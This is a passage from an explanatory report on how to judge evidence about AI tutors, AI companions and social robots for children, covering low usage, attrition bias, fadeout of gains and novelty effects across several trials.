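If researchers run a randomized trial and then exclude pupils in the product group who used the product too little, the What Works Clearinghouse considers the random assignment compromised and reviews the study as non-randomized. Claims based only on pupils who used a product enough also appear outside research. One school district official told LA School Report that pupils who used an AI reading tutor for the recommended number of minutes had made progress in phonics.

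### How much pupils use AI tutors

The first large studies in schools are discouraging about whether AI tutors hold pupils' attention better than a page of exercises, even though a tutor can answer a pupil's own question. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools. Some children used it alone, and others had a human helper who encouraged them but did not teach reading. The provider recommended at least 30 minutes a week.

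Of the children meant to use the tutor alone, only 60.7% in one district and 53.3% in the other ever used it. Average use, including children who never logged on, was about 2 minutes a week in the first district and 5 in the second. The trials lasted between 14 and 31 weeks, but children used the tutor in only four or five of those weeks on average. The children who used it tended to be higher achievers. Human helpers increased average use by about 1 minute a week in one district and 4 in the other, with no detectable improvement in reading.

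These results do not show that the tutor fails when children use it. As Robinson says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial of Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in compulsory remedial mathematics sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools. In the second year, 96% of the pupils with access messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. During that year, pupils still in the sessions increased their weekly practice from 42 to 48 minutes, while their conversations with Khanmigo stayed at about 2.6 a week.

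Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students. Older students behave similarly. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that one professor found students ignored the AI tools unless they earned marks for using them.

Companions may do better, since chatting to a friendly character is less like homework, but nobody sets aside a compulsory half hour for it. Families have stopped using home robots, and adults have dropped out of companion studies, so researchers should expect both disuse and dropout.

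### When is it fair to look only at users?

Developers can reasonably reply that intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of a school or parent providing a product, whether or not it gets used. Someone who intends to use it properly wants to know the effect of using it, much as a patient wants to know whether a drug works when taken. But comparing diligent users with everybody else doesn't answer that question either, because the two groups differ in more than how much they use the product.

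To test whether using a product more helps children, researchers can randomly assign something that increases use. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, did this with Khan Academy in India. Supervised support in schools raised use from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. This is good evidence that the program can work when pupils use it a lot, although the support may also have helped them in other ways.

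A less reliable method is to follow the same pupils as their circumstances change. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), by Eames and colleagues, did this using differences in how much classrooms used Khan Academy. Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* explains that a pupil's scores improve when the pupil moves from a classroom that uses the program little to one that uses it a lot. Following the same pupils accounts for stable differences between them, such as general ability, but the new classroom may also have a better teacher. The researchers checked for this and consider it a much less likely explanation than the practice itself.

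Researchers can also estimate the effect on users from an ordinary randomized trial by dividing the intention-to-treat result by the share of people who used the product. In the worked example, that gives 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3 points. The calculation is valid if being given the companion had no effect on the 40 who stopped, and if nobody in the comparison group had one. In the version where the true effect on users was 3 points, those who stopped also benefited slightly (they stayed level when they would otherwise have lost half a point), so 3.3 is a little too high, though much closer than 4.

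Oreopoulos and Low, the researchers in Tennessee, lead with the effect of assigning pupils to the program, which was 0.06 SD per school year across both years and 0.08 SD in the second year. Khan prefers 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full second year of participation, because about two in five pupils had left the remedial sessions by the end. The smaller figures are more useful to a school deciding whether to offer the program, since some of its pupils will leave too, while 0.14 SD is the better estimate for a pupil who will attend all year. None of these figures estimates the chatbot's contribution, because the program also included a good deal of ordinary practice.

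Oreopoulos and Low calculated the 0.14 SD by keeping every pupil in the analysis and scaling up the overall effect to allow for time spent outside the program. Khan wrongly describes it as the result of isolating the pupils who stayed in the sessions for the whole year. Oreopoulos and Low had good reason to avoid that comparison. Pupils left when their mathematics improved enough, so if the program worked, it would lose the pupils it had helped most, and comparing only those who remained could make it look useless. In practice, restricting the analysis in this way barely changed the average effect per term, but it left the two groups less evenly matched at the start.

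Khan also argues that the effect might have been larger if the pupils who improved most had stayed. That is possible, but the 0.14 SD estimate depends on the assumption that pupils got no benefit from the program in the terms after they left. If some of the benefit lasted, the estimate is too high.

The same thing could happen with a companion that works. A shy child might practise conversations with it, make two friends at school and no longer need it. By month six, the remaining users might be mostly children it did not help, and an analysis of only those users would leave out the children it helped most. Excluding children who quit can therefore understate a product's benefits as well as overstate them. Researchers need to find out why children stopped and, if possible, measure how those children are doing.

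### How dropout can imitate or hide a novelty effect

Changes in who remains in a study can look like changes in the people themselves. In the Tennessee data, among pupils observed in both years, those first assigned to the program in the second year gained 0.22 SD more than pupils who were never assigned to it. Those in their second year of assignment gained only 0.09 SD more. The program may have become familiar and less interesting, but the pupils who had responded best in the first year were also more likely to have left the remedial sessions. Because of this and the small groups, Oreopoulos and Low say they cannot separate these explanations.

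Dropout can also hide boredom. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) followed 11,406 students at several institutions through a semester with an AI tutor, which 60.8% of them used at least once. The number of users peaked early and then fell, while the average use per user rose steadily. Some students may have come to like the tutor more as they got to know it, and a developer could present the rise as proof of this, but the average would also rise if the casual users left. If five children have one conversation a week with a companion and five have nine, the average is five. When the first five quit, the average rises to nine, though no child is talking to the companion more than before.

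A long trial with heavy dropout can mislead more than a short one that measures everybody. Suppose a companion raises children's scores by 3 points at week 4 but has no effect by month 12. A four-week trial with no dropout would correctly find the 3-point gain, and a careful reader would know that the result doesn't cover anything after week 4.

In a hypothetical 12-month trial of the same companion, each group has 100 children. By the end of the year, half the children in each group have gained 4 points and half have lost 4, for reasons unrelated to the companion. Forty comparison children don't answer the final questionnaire, 20 from each half, so the average change among those who do is still zero. Forty children in the companion group don't answer either, but all of them had falling scores and blamed the companion for not helping. The remaining 60 have gained an average of 2.7 points.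 The trial would appear to show that nearly all the early benefit had lasted a year, when none of it had. Differential attrition, the usual warning sign, would be zero because both groups lost the same number of children.

More participants can make this problem worse. In *Asymdystopia*, Deke et al. (2017) calculated that a constant attrition bias of 0.05 SD produces more false positives as studies become able to detect smaller effects. If a product had no effect, a simple trial with this bias and 200 children in each group would still find a statistically significant effect about 8% of the time, compared with the usual 5%. With 5,000 in each group, it would do so about 71% of the time, because the trial would be precise enough to detect the bias, which researchers would mistake for a benefit.

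## Do gains survive after use stops?

In education, much of the benefit that researchers measure at the end of a programme tends to disappear within a year or two. This fadeout is a separate problem from the novelty effect. Even if a trial lost no participants and ran until the novelty wore off, parents would still not know what to expect after their child stopped using the companion.

### Losing a skill, or being caught up

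An effect size can shrink because the children who had the product got worse or because the children without it improved. Suppose a company designs a companion to teach children how to start conversations, and researchers score the children on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. Both groups start with an average of 50. The researchers test everyone at the end of the trial, take the companions back, and test again six months later.

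| | Companion group | Comparison group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of trial | 56 | 52 | 0.4 SD |
| Six months later, if the companion group forgets | 53 | 52 | 0.1 SD |
| Six months later, if the comparison group catches up | 58 | 57 | 0.1 SD |

Readers cannot tell from the effect sizes alone whether the children who used the companion forgot or the others caught up. If the users forgot, they lost half of what they had gained since the start, whereas if the others caught up, nobody lost anything and the companion just helped its users reach the same level sooner.

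When programmes teach young children academic skills, the comparison group usually seems to catch up. *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of Building Blocks, a preschool mathematics curriculum, with 834 children in 30 American schools. At the end of the preschool year, children who had followed it were 0.63 SD ahead of the comparison group. About 40% of that lead remained two years later, and almost none by fourth grade (age 9 or 10). Both groups kept improving in the first two years, but the comparison group improved faster. *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements* reports a trial of a British language programme in which the lead fell in the same way, from 0.33 to 0.22 SD.

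Forgetting still accounted for roughly a quarter of the first-year fadeout in the Building Blocks trial. Effect sizes can also shrink when the gap in points between the groups stays the same. If the standard deviation of children's scores rises from 10 points to 16 as they grow older, a steady 4-point lead falls from 0.4 to 0.25 SD. Bailey and colleagues think such changes in scale are too small to fully explain fadeout.

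In a randomized trial, the comparison group shows how the children who took part would have done without the programme. If the two groups are level two years later, the children who took part have the skills they would have had anyway. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) therefore disagree with some education researchers, who see catching up as good news because the children who missed out end up learning the same things.

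That argument is right about skills, but it matters less for loneliness. Learning to count six months early is worth little if everyone can count by age six, but six months of feeling less lonely are worth having even if the comparison children later make friends and feel just as well. Bailey, Watts and Hart accept that making children better off temporarily is good. They object that people often justify spending on education by promising long-term effects, then treat fadeout as something everyone expected. Companies that sell AI companions could do the same.

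### How much usually remains

In *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues combined 86 randomized trials involving 56,662 children and adolescents. Each trial measured the same outcome at the end of a programme and again at least six months later. The programmes included teaching in reading, mathematics and social skills, as well as drug-use prevention.

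Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout*, report average effects from the same collection of trials. Children who took part were 0.30 SD ahead at the end, 0.21 SD ahead 6 to 12 months later, and 0.07 SD ahead after one to two years. The last figure is much less certain because it comes from only 90 outcomes, compared with 431 at 6 to 12 months. Of the 199 effects larger than 0.20 SD at the end of a programme, only 37 had not shrunk a year later. Some of that shrinkage would have happened without any fadeout, because results selected for being large tend to be inflated by chance.

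Watts and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts the effect at 6 to 12 months from the effect at the end:

later effect = 0.06 + 0.46 × effect at the end

An effect of 0.30 SD at the end of a programme predicts an effect of about 0.20 SD later, a loss of roughly a third. An effect of 0.15 SD predicts 0.13 SD later, so nearly all of it remains. Small effects seem to last better because the regression line has a constant of 0.06, which means it predicts a later effect of 0.06 SD even when a programme had no measurable effect at the end. The constant may reflect benefits that the first measurement missed.

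When Hart and colleagues compared effects of the same initial size, social-emotional and cognitive gains lasted about equally well at 6 to 12 months. After one to two years, the cognitive gains had, if anything, lasted better. These results don't support the popular idea that social and emotional gains last longer than academic ones. The raw averages seem to support it, because programmes that targeted social-emotional skills had an average effect of 0.20 SD at the end and 0.18 SD at 6 to 12 months, while the average for other programmes fell from 0.43 to 0.25 SD. But the social-emotional gains also started much smaller.

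In *Using experimental variation*, Hart, Botvin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a single study. After one year, about 40% of the effect on cognitive skills remained, compared with about 20% of the effect on social-emotional skills, although the second estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

A more encouraging meta-analysis of 82 school programmes, *Promoting Positive Youth Development Through School-Based Social and Emotional Learning Interventions* (2017), found that pupils who took part still had better social-emotional skills, attitudes and well-being than comparison pupils when followed up 6 months to 18 years later. The two findings are compatible, because an effect can halve and still be greater than zero. Hart and colleagues drew some of their trials from this meta-analysis.

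The programmes most like AI companions are probably those that targeted psychological well-being. Their average effect was 0.12 SD when the programmes ended and 0.05 SD at 6 to 12 months, and the later effect was not statistically significant. There were few of these programmes, and none involved a chatbot that a child could grow fond of.

The formula probably overestimates how much of a companion's benefit would last. It predicts that an effect of 0.30 SD in a four-week trial would shrink to 0.20 SD some 6 to 12 months after the children gave the companions back. But the programmes in the meta-analysis lasted seven months on average, and most of them taught something. If a companion makes a child less lonely mainly by being there in the evenings, most of the benefit could end as soon as the child gives it back.

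### What might make a gain last

Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions*, propose several conditions under which gains should persist. One is that the programme teaches a "trifecta" skill, meaning one that can be taught, matters for later life, and is unlikely to develop without the programme. Few skills meet all three criteria. Counting doesn't meet the third, because nearly all children learn it soon after starting school. General intelligence is important, but programmes have rarely managed to raise it for long. Their tentative list of trifecta skills includes algebra, advanced literacy and academic motivation.

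By this reasoning, if a companion teaches a typical five-year-old to take turns in conversation, other children should catch up, since most of them will learn it in the playground. An isolated twelve-year-old with few chances to practise might keep the advantage longer.

A temporary gain can also have lasting effects if it comes at the right moment. Bailey and colleagues call this getting a "foot in the door". In one of their examples, American college students received text messages about how and when to reapply for financial aid. Among community-college students, the messages raised the share still enrolled in the spring of their second year by 14 percentage points. This benefit didn't depend on whether the students remembered how the aid form worked. A companion might do something similar by giving a nervous child enough confidence to talk to classmates in the first week at a new school.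 The child could keep the resulting friendships even if the confidence faded by Christmas.

The other proposed condition is a "sustaining environment", meaning that what follows the programme has to build on it. A child who has practised conversation, for example, needs someone to talk to. The evidence for this condition is mixed. Bailey, Watts and Hart cite a study in which the effects of Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor families, lasted longer among children who went on to better-funded schools. They also cite an experiment in which the benefits of having a good teacher faded just as much when the next year's teacher was good too. Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, found that the effects of a preschool mathematics curriculum faded faster at sites where children learned more in the following year. Good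 teaching may help children who missed the curriculum most, because they have more left to learn.

Fadeout remains hard to predict. Watts, Hart and Bailey tested whether persistence depended on twelve features, including a programme's length, the children's age and the involvement of parents. Once they accounted for the size of the effect at the end of the programme, these features did very little to predict persistence. Effects did persist better in programmes for older children than in early-childhood programmes (56% against 33% at 6 to 12 months), as we would expect if young children pick up basic skills anyway. But with twelve comparisons, a difference like that could easily arise by chance, and it was reversed at one to two years. A company therefore can't argue from a companion's design that its benefits will last, so someone has to measure them after children stop using it.

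Researchers can also measure the wrong outcome. The best-known case is the Perry Preschool Project, which gave poor children in Michigan an intensive preschool education in the 1960s. Their IQ lead over the comparison group fell from 0.75 SD at age 5 to 0.08 SD by age 8, yet as adults they earned more and committed fewer crimes. Bailey, Watts and Hart found 29 programmes with results from adulthood, and the average effect was positive but only about 0.05 SD. So fadeout on one questionnaire does not prove that a companion did a child no lasting good. But these findings would be a weak basis for claiming that it did, since researchers still can't explain where most of the adult effects come from.

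### Gains that depend on having the tool

Sometimes AI improves a child's work without improving the child's own ability, so there is no gain to fade. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The trial took place in about 50 ordinary classrooms in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised without AI, another used a version of ChatGPT that would answer their questions, and a third used a version that gave hints without giving away the answer. All three groups then took a test without AI.

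| Condition | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving version | 127% more | About the same |

The figures in the table come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students with the hint-giving version of ChatGPT solved nearly 23 practice problems for every 10 solved by students working alone, but they did no better on the test. A developer who reported only the practice results would make the product look very effective.

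*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the AI as a "crutch" and so did worse when they had to work alone. The hints largely removed the harm, so design clearly matters. But the hint-giving version did not teach students more than ordinary practice did, which is a much higher standard than preventing harm. The students used GPT-4, which current models far surpass. A newer model might well teach better, but it would also be easier to rely on.

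According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, students who had AI help were too optimistic about their learning. Children may likewise be too optimistic when they report that a companion has made them better at talking to people.

A companion could become a similar crutch. A child might ask it what to text a classmate and send whatever it suggests. The texts would improve and the classmate would reply more often, but the child may be no better at conversation in the lunch queue. A companion that asked "What do you think she'd like to hear about?" might avoid the problem, or it might be like the hint-giving tutor, harmless but no better than practising without it.

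### Half an hour, three months later

Jessica Schleider, a psychologist who develops very short treatments, has good evidence that a programme doesn't have to be long to have a lasting effect. She and her colleagues randomly assigned 2,452 Americans aged 13 to 16 with raised symptoms of depression to one of three online programmes. Each programme was a single session of about 20 to 30 minutes, which the teenagers completed by themselves (Healio, *Online interventions reduce teens' depression symptoms*, 2022).

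One programme used behavioural activation, which encourages people to do more of the things they enjoy or value. Another taught that personal traits can change. The third offered general support and served as the comparison. Three months later, according to Physician's Weekly, teenagers who had done either of the first two programmes had fewer depressive symptoms and felt less hopeless than the comparison group. The effect on symptoms was small, at about 0.18 SD, but the programmes took only half an hour.

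Novelty is a poor explanation for this result because the teenagers had not used the programme for three months, and the comparison group had also received something new. Without that group, the researchers might also have credited the programmes with improvement that would have happened anyway, since people who join a study when they feel particularly low tend to feel better later.

The trial's findings are limited because most of the participants were girls, all of them had come through social media, and it took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many teenagers had lost their usual activities. Three months is also shorter than the shortest follow-up that Hart and colleagues accepted, but it is long enough for some effects to fade. Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2020) describe a meta-analysis of programmes to improve students' learning in which the average effect was 0.45 SD at the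 end of the programmes and 0.10 SD in the studies with a follow-up three or four months later.

One possible reason half an hour could have an effect that lasts for months is that the teenagers kept doing what they had learned. Someone who decides during the session to start swimming again may still be swimming in the spring, and the swimming keeps their mood up. The National Elf Service's *Just one shot at it* describes single-session programmes as containing the full dose of the active ingredient in one visit, partly because many people who start a longer treatment never go back after the first appointment. Most AI companions, by contrast, depend on the user coming back.

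Schleider's trial shows that a study of a brief intervention can support a claim that a benefit outlasts use if the follow-up is long enough. It does not show that one chat with a companion would help for three months.

A year-long trial that ended while the children still had their companions could not show that gains last after use stops, even if the children were less lonely than the comparison group at every monthly check. After giving the companions up, they might stay less lonely, return to where they would have been without them, or end up worse off, like the Turkish students who lost access to ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers could find out by checking on the same children again six months after the companions had gone.

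## What happens when children meet the same robot repeatedly?

Children usually lose some interest in a robot within a few meetings, although the interest can return and the robot doesn't always cause the decline. Social robots are built to talk, gesture and play with people. Like AI companions, and unlike a mathematics program, they are supposed to work partly because the child enjoys their company. Studies of them are therefore the closest older evidence on how AI companions might fare once children get used to them.

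Most studies of children and robots are short, like those of companions. *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (Rudenko, Rudenko and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of robots in education and healthcare. In nearly half of them, the children met the robot only once, for 25 minutes at most. The longer studies described below date from 2004 to 2022. Their robots mostly followed scripts and struggled to understand children's speech, and some needed an adult to press a button when the child had finished talking.

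### Interest usually falls early

In 2004, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues reported a trial in which two identical English-speaking humanoid robots spent two weeks in the corridors of a Japanese elementary school. During breaks, 119 first graders (aged 6 or 7) and 109 sixth graders (aged 11 or 12) could play with them. The children crowded around the robots in the first week, but most had lost interest by the second. Kanda and colleagues thought the robots' arrival had raised expectations that the robots could not meet.

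That explanation is plausible. More than 200 children shared two robots, usually in a crowd, so no child can have had much time to get bored. First graders were with friends for 63% of the time they spent with the robots, and sixth graders for 72%. A child alone in a bedroom with a companion would interact with it far more, and might tire of it sooner or find it more interesting.

The researchers also tested the children's English. Time spent with the robots in the first week did not predict improvement, but time in the second week did, with an effect size of 0.33 SD. This may reflect which children kept coming, rather than learning that began once the excitement had died down. Nobody assigned children to spend longer with the robots in the second week, and the few who kept coming were unusual. According to Rudenko and colleagues, they tended to know a little English already or to have some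 interest in it. Two children kept visiting because they felt sorry for a robot that nobody else was playing with. The analysis adjusted for English scores at the start of the trial, which deals with some of the differences in ability but not with differences in keenness, and keener children may well have practised English elsewhere too.

Shiomi, Kanda and colleagues (2015) had a similar difficulty interpreting their study of a robot that answered children's science questions. The class as a whole became no more curious about science, and only the children who had chosen to ask the robot questions showed gains. The robot may have made these children more curious, or they may have asked questions because their curiosity was already growing.

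In the first week of Kanda's trial, when the robots were new and the children were most excited, those who spent the most time with the robots learned no more English than the others, and if anything slightly less. A one-week study that only counted visits would therefore have made the robots look successful, even though an English test would have shown no benefit.

Children's social behaviour towards a robot may fade more slowly than their eagerness to visit it. For *Robots Tutoring Children*, Serholt and Barendregt (2016) filmed 30 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 13 over three sessions with a robot that taught map reading. The robot was the upper body of a small humanoid called Nao, fixed to a large touchscreen table. It estimated pupils' feelings from their faces and their progress from what they did on the screen. It could not understand speech, and the researchers told the pupils so.

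At the start of each session, the robot greeted the pupil by name and asked if they were ready. From the second session, it also praised something the pupil had done last time. Serholt and Barendregt recorded whether pupils looked at the robot's face, smiled, spoke or gestured in reply. These responses became slightly less common over the three sessions, most clearly after the greeting, but did not disappear. When the robot praised them, pupils looked at its face and gestured about as often as before, or slightly more. One pupil talked to the robot while acknowledging that it couldn't hear.

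Later researchers have cited this study as showing a drastic fall, which overstates the result. The fall is also hard to interpret. People greet a stranger more elaborately than someone they saw last week, so a pupil who stops waving at a robot may just be getting used to it. A few pupils, mainly the 13-year-olds, did go from chatting with the robot to ignoring it, and Serholt and Barendregt thought they were disappointed by what it could do. The study had no comparison group, and it included only the 30 pupils, out of 43 in the wider trial, who had completed at least three sessions. If some of the other 13 had lost interest, leaving them out would make the fall look smaller than it was.

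### A robot compared with a tablet

The best test of whether a robot adds anything over several weeks comes from L2TOR, a European project on teaching young children a second language. Vogt, van den Berghe and colleagues taught English words to Dutch five-year-olds in seven one-to-one lessons (*Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots*, 2019). They published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which made it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

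All the lessons used a game on a tablet. In the first, animals had escaped from their cages at a zoo, and the child dragged them back while learning "one", "two", "three" and "add". The first six lessons each introduced five or six words, and the seventh reviewed all 34. Lessons lasted 16 to 19 minutes on average and were spread over about four weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned children to four groups, keeping the groups balanced. In the first group, a Nao robot sat beside the tablet, explained the game, gave feedback, and acted out each English word whenever it said the word. The second group had the same robot without these gestures, though it still pointed at things. The third group had only the tablet. The researchers hid the robot in a large bag and played its voice through the tablet's speakers, so the children heard the same lesson. The fourth group had no English lessons but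 danced with the robot in three sessions of about five minutes.

The researchers introduced the robot to the children as Robin, a fellow learner. The robot could detect from the tablet whether a child had moved the right object, but it could not detect what the child had said. After the child spoke, an adult sitting behind the child pressed a button, and the robot gave praise whether or not the word was right.

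The table shows how many of the 34 English words the children could translate into Dutch. The scores come from the preprint of *Second Language Tutoring using Social Robots*, which covers 192 children. The published paper covers 194 and reaches the same conclusions.

| Group | Before the lessons | Up to 2 days after | 2 to 5 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with gestures | 3.4 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
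| Robot without gestures | 3.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Tablet only | 3.9 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| Dancing, no lessons | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

All three groups that received lessons learned more than the group that danced. The robot groups did no better than the tablet group, and the gestures made no difference. Children found it easier to pick the right picture for a word than to translate it, but the pattern across groups was the same on both tasks.

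The trial was large for this field, but it could still have missed a small advantage for the robot. Individual scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 5 words in the groups that had lessons, so by a rough calculation the results can't rule out a difference of about a word and a half between robot and tablet. A gain that small would have some value, but it would be a poor return on the price of a humanoid robot if the school already had the tablet.

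The children in the dancing group also had the excitement of meeting the robot, so that excitement can't explain why the other groups learned more. But the dancing group spent much less time with it, and the trial doesn't show how well a human teacher would have taught the same lessons.

The last column of the table shows whether the benefit lasted after the lessons ended. Two to five weeks later, the children who had taken the lessons still scored about four words higher than the dancing group, and their scores had risen slightly. Vogt and colleagues suggest that newly learned words need time to settle, but the dancing group's scores rose too, perhaps because children learned from taking the tests or from classmates. Educational gains tend to shrink over six months or more, which is much longer than this delay, so the results are encouraging but weak evidence of a lasting gain, for the tablet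 as much as for the robot.

The robot may have added so little because it distracted the children from the game. The researchers point out that nearly everything happened on the tablet. Some of the robot's gestures were also hard to read. Nao has three fingers on each hand and can only move them together, so it signalled "two" by showing the back of its hand and "three" by showing the palm. The children saw this from the side, which the designers had not allowed for.

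Konijn, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Social Robots for (Second) Language Learning in (Migrant) Primary School Children*, tested whether a robot would do better without a tablet competing for the child's attention. The study included 63 Dutch pupils aged 4 to 6, most of whom had parents from a migrant background. A Nao robot, partly operated by an adult, told stories to 43 of them and asked them to point at pictures on a printed sheet. A tablet told the same stories to the other 20. Each child had three sessions of about ten minutes, a week apart.

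Children were more engaged with the robot than with the tablet in all three sessions, and enjoyed it more. The robot group's engagement and enjoyment did not change significantly over the three weeks. The difference in learning between the two groups was much smaller. The robot group had no significant advantage immediately after the last session, but it showed larger learning gains on a test two weeks later.

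This result is less secure than the one from L2TOR. The groups were smaller, the adults who rated engagement could see which device the child was using, and the researchers left out four children with unusually high or low scores. The children spent about half an hour with the robot over three sessions, compared with roughly two hours in L2TOR. Konijn and colleagues introduced the children to the robot beforehand to reduce its novelty, but Dutch children of this age already knew tablets well, and a robot was probably still exciting the third time they met it. The researchers cite a recommendation that such studies run for at least eight sessions.

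### Was it the robot or the lessons?

The tablet-only group in L2TOR makes it possible to check whether any decline in children's attention to the robot over the weeks was due to the novelty effect. In *Engagement in longitudinal child-robot language learning interactions*, De Haas, Vogt and colleagues (2022) rated the children's engagement from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), using two two-minute video clips from each lesson.

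The study used separate ratings for two kinds of engagement. Task engagement meant concentrating on the lesson, including anything the robot asked the child to do as part of it. Robot engagement meant treating the robot as a partner, for example by looking at it, talking to it or copying its movements. The two were only moderately correlated (0.52), since a child can be absorbed in the zoo game while ignoring the robot, or vice versa.

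| Average rating | Lesson 1 | Lesson 3 | Lesson 4 | Lesson 6 | Lesson 7 (recap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task engagement: robot with gestures | 3.96 | 3.31 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 3.41 |
| Task engagement: robot without gestures | 4.02 | 3.54 | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.68 |
| Task engagement: tablet only | 4.01 | 3.72 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.43 |
| Robot engagement: with gestures | 3.78 | 3.35 | 2.80 | 3.14 | 3.54 |
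| Robot engagement: without gestures | 3.52 | 3.25 | 2.81 | 3.08 | 2.94 |

All three groups started with task engagement scores of about 4, and their scores fell by 0.8 or 0.9 points (about 1.2 standard deviations) between the first and sixth lessons. If the robot's novelty had been holding the children's attention, the robot groups should have started ahead of the tablet group and then lost their lead. Most likely, the children tired of the lessons themselves, whether they were taught with a robot or a tablet.

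De Haas and colleagues call the fall consistent with a novelty effect. It may have been one in a looser sense, because the game and the talking tablet were also new to the children. A group taught the same words from picture cards would have helped to distinguish the technology's fading novelty from ordinary boredom.

The evidence that the groups' ratings fell at the same rate is also weaker than the size of the trial suggests. The main statistical test needed a rating for every lesson, but some videos were too dark, incomplete or interrupted to rate. The reported degrees of freedom imply that the test included only 26 of the 162 children. The averages in the table draw on many more children and show much the same pattern, but the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups.

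This matters even more for robot engagement, whose fall was not statistically significant. That test seems to have included only 15 children, and among those with the gesturing robot the average dropped by almost a full point between the first and fourth lessons. It is therefore unclear whether interest in the robot lasted better than interest in the task.

Children were more engaged with the robot when it gestured (3.39 on average, against 3.11), but they learned no more words from it. Across all the children, those who were more engaged knew slightly more words at the later test, but the strongest correlation was 0.15, so engagement was associated with only about 2% of the variation in scores. Children who knew more English before the lessons were also slightly more engaged. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to judge an AI companion by how absorbed a child looks, because a designer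 can make a machine more appealing without making it more useful.

### Why interest sometimes holds up or returns

Repetition is the most obvious reason children lose interest. De Haas and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Salter and colleagues in which children had lost interest after three sessions with a robot that kept repeating its behaviour. In a 2007 study by Tanaka and colleagues, a small humanoid robot called QRIO joined a class of 12 toddlers for 45 sessions. The toddlers' interest fell quickly and came back only when the researchers gave the robot new things to do.

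Older children showed a similar pattern. In a study published in 2020, Davison and colleagues left a robot unsupervised in a school for four months so that children aged 6 to 10 could do science activities with it whenever they liked. Their interest dropped, then rose again when the robot introduced new material.

If new material revives a child's interest in a robot, it is unclear whether the novelty effect has ended or been renewed. The difference may not matter much to a child who is still enjoying the robot, but it matters to a parent deciding whether to buy one. If the effect has been renewed, the benefit depends on someone continuing to supply new material.

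New content may not keep children engaged if the format stays the same. Each of the first six L2TOR lessons had new words, and most had a new setting, but engagement still fell. In all six, the child heard a word, touched a picture, repeated the word and did a task with it. In the final lesson, children instead filled a photo album with pictures from all the earlier lessons, and task engagement rose in every group. Children also became more interested in the gesturing robot again, perhaps because it now used dozens of different gestures instead of repeating a few. But the last lesson differed in other ways too. The children recognised the words, had more to do on the screen, and heard from the robot that this was their last time together.

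A second trial, reported by Kanda and colleagues in 2007, suggests that the farewell might have mattered more than it seems. A robot spent two months with a class of 37 children aged 10 and 11 and joined them for 32 half-hour breaks. To try to fix the problems of the first trial, the researchers had the robot learn the children's names and reveal more about itself to those who spent longer with it. After two hours with a child, for instance, it might say that it liked chattering. Rudenko and colleagues report that the children's interest still fell after the initial excitement, then rose in the last two weeks, when they heard that the robot would soon be leaving.

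The children more likely enjoyed the robot more because they wanted to make the most of it before it went, although this rise could easily be mistaken for a familiarization effect. A researcher who measures enjoyment only in the final week of a trial may pick up the same effect, and could learn little from it about an AI companion that the child expects to keep.

The average also hid large differences between children. Ten of the 37 spent longer with the robot than the rest. Children who said they wanted to be friends with it tended to play with it longer, while those who wanted to know how it worked tended to play with it less. Some of the ten were simply children who usually played indoors, where the robot was. So even if most children tire of a companion within weeks, a minority may become attached to it, and a study that reports only the average could miss both the children the companion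 helps most and those it might harm.

Robots that adapt to the child may hold interest better, but the evidence comes from small studies. In a 2019 study of 24 children, Ahmad and colleagues found that engagement stayed level over a few sessions when a robot teaching words in an invented language adjusted its behaviour to the children's emotions. Rudenko and colleagues also cite work suggesting that children will talk for longer with a robot that remembers earlier conversations, as many AI companions now do.

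The best-known example is iCat, a robot that Leite and colleagues designed to respond with empathy to children as they played chess. Children met it five times over five weeks. De Haas and colleagues say in one place that engagement stayed the same, but elsewhere they list Leite's research among studies that found a decline. Even if engagement held, the chess could be the reason, since every game is different and a child who likes chess may want another game whatever the opponent.

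These studies differ too much to show which factor matters most. The robots that kept children's interest tended to adapt or introduce new material, but their studies also involved fewer children, older children or less frequent sessions. Children who played chess with a robot once a week had time to look forward to the next game, whereas the pupils in Kanda's first trial could see the robots whenever they walked down the corridor.

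### What families do with a robot at home

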